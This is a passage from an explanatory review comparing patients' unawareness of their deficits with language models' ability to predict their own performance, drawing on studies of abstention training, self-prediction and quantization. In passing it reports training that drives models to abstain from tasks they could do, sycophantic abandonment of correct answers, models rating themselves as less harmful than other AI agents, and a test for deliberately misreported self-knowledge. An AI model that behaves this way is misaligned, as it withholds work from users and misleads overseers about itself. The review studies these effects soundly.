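Developers can also train a model to act on its limits without stating a probability. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value in between for stopping safely, for example by answering "I don't know". If the reward for stopping is 0.4, the model should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 40 percent.

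With standard training methods, this reward could produce a model that did nothing but stop. In a maze experiment, an agent that earned 0.4 for going to a safe square instead of the goal soon went there every time. Once it almost never tried for the goal, it had hardly any successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues changed what the training maximises to

(1 − v) × log(chance of success) + v × log(1 − chance of error)

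where v is the value of stopping. The first logarithm falls steeply as the chance of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task.

They used this method on language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a model trained to attempt everything gave wrong answers 79.1 percent of the time. The most cautious setting reduced this to 8.9 percent and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. If the first model answered every problem, it solved about 21 percent of them, while the cautious model answered about 27 percent and solved about 18 percent. If the cautious model had chosen at random which problems to skip, it would have solved about 6 percent.

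The model therefore distinguished well between problems it could and could not solve, unlike the contractors that earned more mainly by declining more offers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a related method in which the user sets the required accuracy in the prompt and the model decides which questions to answer. A model could do both without noticing that a particular attempt is failing. Competition problems vary widely in difficulty, so a model could avoid most of its errors by learning which kinds of problem it usually gets wrong. To find out whether it had learned more than that, researchers would have to compare its successful and failed attempts at the same problem, as Hathidara did.

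## How far the comparison between patients and language models holds

Clinicians take a patient's prediction as evidence of what he believes about his own memory. A language model's overconfident prediction can be similar evidence of what the model believes about itself only if the prediction is about that particular model. The prediction might instead be a judgement of how hard the task is for AI models in general.

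### Whether a model's prediction is about itself

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviour and ability. The 12 include three models counted twice, with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and another measured its accuracy on exam questions in different subjects. The models predicted their results for each situation or subject, and the researchers correlated these predictions with their actual results.

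When models predicted their own behaviour from only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they could see the exact questions. When they saw the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so asking models about themselves had no detectable benefit over asking about AI agents in general.

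A model's predictions about itself correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The average of the other models' self-predictions correlated more strongly with the model's behaviour (0.35), but this comparison favours the group because averaging several predictions removes some of their random error.

The evaluation of accuracy is the closest to a clinical prediction test, and on it the models had little about themselves to know, because they largely found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the variation between subjects that is specific to one model as

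model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's accuracy and the average accuracy of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement error allows. On this evaluation r averaged 0.83. If c were 0.85, the share would be about 0.05, close to their estimate of 0.04. A model that knows which subjects are hard for AI models can therefore predict its own scores fairly well without knowing anything about itself. The self-predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.43, and the predictions about AI agents in general correlated with it at 0.40.

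Self-knowledge would be more useful where models differ. In one evaluation, agents handled airline bookings while a simulated customer pressed them to break the airline's rules. Most of the reliable variation in the agents' behaviour was model-specific, yet their self-predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with what they did. This result is less certain because the evaluation compared only seven situations and the models saw only the start of each conversation.

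*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* compares models in pairs. When one model predicts that it can answer a question and another predicts that it can't, the first should do better if the predictions reflect each model's own abilities. On general-knowledge questions the correlation was only about 0.04, and it disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models often solved the problem before giving their prediction.

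People's predictions can be generic too. In Bertrand's study, neither the patients nor the healthy people could tell how their digit span compared with other people's before they had tried to repeat any digits. But a generic guess misleads a patient more than it misleads a model, because the patient's memory has become worse than most people's, while a model tends to fail where other models fail.

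### Evidence that models can predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) reached the more favourable conclusion that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character. According to Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, each model predicted its own answers better than other models trained on the same facts did.

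Song and colleagues object that a model may predict its own answers better than another model does only because the two models differ. A near-identical model, with similar training and tendencies, might predict those answers just as well. To test whether a model has access to itself that other models lack, they compared very similar models, including versions of one model that began training from different random numbers.

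In one study, researchers gave 21 language models pairs of sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model found more probable, then asked the model which was better. The models did well by both methods, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. In a second experiment, on predicting the next word, the researchers also found no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities.

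These results don't contradict Binder's, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves. Training may create an ability that models otherwise lack. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some things about themselves, but only of the kind they had practised. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

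Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's single answers may be easier to predict than its success rate because the model may already be computing features of its answer as it reads a question, and training can connect its report to that computation. No single computation contains the model's success rate over many questions. Forecasting success on a single task falls somewhere between predicting an answer and predicting a rate. The most direct evidence on such forecasts is still Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two trained models of similar ability, which each predicted their own success slightly better than the other's.

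### Lowering a model's precision

The quantization experiment by Izawa and colleagues comes closest to studying a patient after a brain lesion. They reduced the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4 and asked the models about their state in 240 wordings, with hidden reasoning switched off.

Even the undamaged models could not report their state reliably, so Izawa and colleagues compared the quantized models' answers with theirs. At 8 bits they found no meaningful change. At 4 bits, one model answered more often that it was quantized, but two others hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantization methods. They attribute the changes at 4 bits to worse performance rather than awareness.

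The models' text, unlike their internal activity, contained hardly any trace of their precision. A probe that used the text identified the precision less than 40 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. This explains why showing the models their own text didn't help. A patient who watches a video of herself can see that her arm stays down, but the models' text gave them almost no such evidence. After training, undamaged models could pick out a 4-bit model's text more than 85 percent of the time if they saw it beside text from the other two versions, but they could rarely identify it on its own.

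Training the models to report their precision didn't carry over to new quantization methods, where the 8-bit models always answered "16-bit". The training also made undamaged models more likely to call themselves abnormal.

These reports describe a state rather than predict a score, and lower precision does not necessarily reduce ability. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, notes that standard tests usually show only small drops in accuracy after quantization. An 8-bit model that denies having an anomaly may therefore be right about what it can do.

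Models can recognise some other disturbances. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed the internal activity of eight models while they processed one sentence, either by adding random noise or by using dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. The models could easily tell which sentence was affected, often with perfect accuracy. One likely reason is that they could compare it with the unaffected sentences around it. Quantization affects every sentence, so a quantized model has no normal activity to compare with.

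A model's description of itself can also change when its weights change. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites work by Vaugrante and colleagues in which models rated themselves as more harmful after training had made them behave harmfully. Their ratings shifted again after further training corrected the behaviour. These ratings are about behaviour, not ability. Training may also teach a model a new description of itself along with the new behaviour, which quantization cannot do.

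### What corresponds at each level

The table sets each kind of awareness beside the nearest test for a model.

| | Patient | Language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual awareness | Says in an interview that his memory is poor | Describes its abilities or reports that it is quantized | The patient can remember having a better memory |
| Anticipatory awareness | Predicts his score on a word list | States its chance of success before a task | The model's forecast may be about AI models in general |
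| Emergent awareness | Notices an error while making toast | Corrects a wrong command partway through a task | Software often tells the model that something went wrong |
| Updating | Predicts a lower score a week after a poor result | Makes lower forecasts in later conversations | The model keeps nothing between conversations unless developers train it further or save a record |

Anticipatory awareness is the easiest to compare because researchers can score overconfidence the same way for patients and models. But the same score can have different causes in a patient and a model, as it can in two patients.

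In tests of emergent awareness, error messages help an agent notice its mistakes. A patient who leaves the bread out of the toaster gets no such message, so a fairer comparison would use agent errors that don't produce one, such as reading the wrong file.

Models can be worse than patients at updating their predictions. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which models, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done. Patients with Alzheimer's disease often lower their predictions right after a memory test, and only later forget what they learned from it. The difference isn't absolute, since some models in the contractor experiment by Barkan and colleagues accepted fewer jobs after failing.

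### Overconfidence without a deficit

An ordinary language model that fails at a coding task has usually not lost an ability it once had, so it is more like a healthy person who overestimates how many words they can remember than like a patient. Patients' errors in predicting their performance are often explained by outdated beliefs about their abilities. Such beliefs can't explain the model's overconfidence in the same way, because most models were never better at the task.

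A model could also hold another kind of outdated belief. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from their training text. Much of that text is about older, weaker systems, so a model that relied on this picture would tend to underestimate itself. Since most models overestimate their success, something else must outweigh this effect.

One possible cause of overconfidence in language models is the reward used in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers were less well calibrated after training on human feedback. This may be because the reward models that score answers tend to favour confident ones. If so, training meant to improve the model made it overconfident, without any damage. Rewarding answers only for being correct can have a similar effect.

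Patients also carry an opinion of themselves from one test to the next, based on years of experience. A model's general confidence is fairly stable across sets of questions too, but it does not come from the model's record of success and failure in use. Like the petrified self, the model's weights stop reflecting new experience, but this is because developers have stopped training it.

Izawa and colleagues also argue that anosognosia results from damage to brain circuits that used to monitor the patient's abilities, whereas language models probably never developed such a system. If so, a therapist can try to help a patient use whatever monitoring remains, but developers would have to build a monitoring system into the model.

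It is hard to tell denial from unawareness in patients, and a similar problem arises with models. When shown the exact questions, the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted harmful behaviour about 9 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they also predicted higher accuracy for themselves. This resembles the patients with hemiplegia who overrated themselves but not an examiner in the same condition. However, a patient may overrate himself because the truth is painful, while a model may do so only because it has learned that favourable answers about itself earn approval.

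Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the models were concealing what they knew. They borrowed a survey method in which the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would show, without identifying which ones. This revealed no hidden self-knowledge, though they acknowledge that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether a model can have something like anosognosia by damaging it and checking whether its predictions fall with its scores. They would first ask the intact model to predict its accuracy on several kinds of task, and then test it. They would then damage it in small steps, repeating the prediction and the test after each step with the same wording and new questions of the same difficulty. This would let them compare the model's predictions before and after damage, which clinicians can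 rarely do because they almost never have a patient's predictions from before the illness.

The researchers should also ask the model how AI models in general would do. The table gives invented results, in percent.

| | Actual score | Prediction for itself | Prediction for AI models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| After the damage, result A | 50 | 55 | 85 |
| After the damage, result B | 50 | 85 | 85 |
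| After the damage, result C | 50 | 55 | 55 |

Result A would be good evidence that the model had detected its own loss of ability. In result C, the damage might have lowered every number the model gives, or the questions might have become harder for the model, which then treats them as hard for everyone.

Result B looks most like anosognosia, but a model that had only ever made generic predictions would produce it too. Researchers would therefore need to start with a task on which the intact model predicts its own results better than a generic forecast does. Blandfort and Pawar's study suggests that such tasks may be hard to find, at least without training the model first.

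No published study seems to have asked damaged models to predict their scores in this way. Wang and Bagci (2026) come closest in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*. They damaged eight models in seven ways, such as adding noise to the weights, removing layers or lowering precision, and increased the damage in steps. The models answered short questions in 16 kinds of task.

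The damaged models still gave fluent answers, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy, as one would expect if models don't fully detect what they have lost. But Wang and Bagci measured confidence as the highest probability a model gave to any of the possible answers, and did not ask the models to predict their own performance. They call this analysis exploratory.

The measure itself could produce part of the gap. With four options, a model that has lost all relevant knowledge is right about 25 percent of the time, but the highest probability it assigns will be above 25 percent unless it rates all four options equally. If it gives one option 40 percent and the others 20 percent each, its confidence is 40 percent and it looks overconfident by 15 points.

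Studies of milder damage found that it lowers confidence, but not selectively. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that quantized models became less confident in right and wrong answers alike. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), 4-bit models were usually slightly less confident than the originals, and one model's confidence fell by 13 percent on one task. Quantization could produce this pattern just by spreading a model's probabilities more evenly, even if the model had no information about which abilities it had lost.

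Cacioli compared one model at two levels of precision on 3,000 trivia questions. Across four subject areas, the AUROC of its confidence ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 at the lower precision and from 0.64 to 0.68 at the higher. The areas ranked in the same order at both levels, although this would happen by chance about one time in 24. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in the answer, so again it was not a prediction made beforehand.

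Wang and Bagci's other results would help in designing the experiment. Different kinds of damage made models lose short-answer abilities in much the same order, and models tended to lose facts with rare answers before facts with common ones. People with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes general knowledge, also lose less familiar knowledge first. The order was similar enough between models that Wang and Bagci could predict a compressed model's accuracy from the effects of damage on other model families. They estimated the strength of the compression from four tasks, and their predictions for the other tasks were typically off by about 12 percentage points.

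The shared order in which models lose abilities gives researchers an outside forecast to compare with the model's own. But a damaged model could also predict which abilities it had lost from general information about which tasks are hard. Better tests of self-knowledge would use cases where the shared order does not hold, such as long reasoning tasks, or a quantization method called GPTQ, under which different models lost abilities in different orders.

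Damage may also make it harder for a model to state its prediction. When Wang and Bagci asked moderately damaged models to write each answer twice, 83 percent of the errors were violations of the required format, and most of those responses still contained the right answer. A model might similarly have a reasonable estimate of its chances but fail to write it as a percentage. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking a yes-or-no question and measuring the probability the model assigns to each reply.

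Researchers could also lower a model's performance without changing its weights by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), changing the temperature altered the accuracy of three of four models without changing how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Izawa and colleagues cite a study in which models were no better at predicting their own temperature than another model's. Neither study asked the models to predict their scores at each setting.

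If a damaged model's predictions stayed too high, researchers could show it its results and ask for new predictions in the same conversation. Lower predictions would suggest that the model could use evidence of failure but had not predicted the failure beforehand. Researchers could also restore the original weights, which no one can do with a patient's brain, and check whether the predictions rose with the scores.
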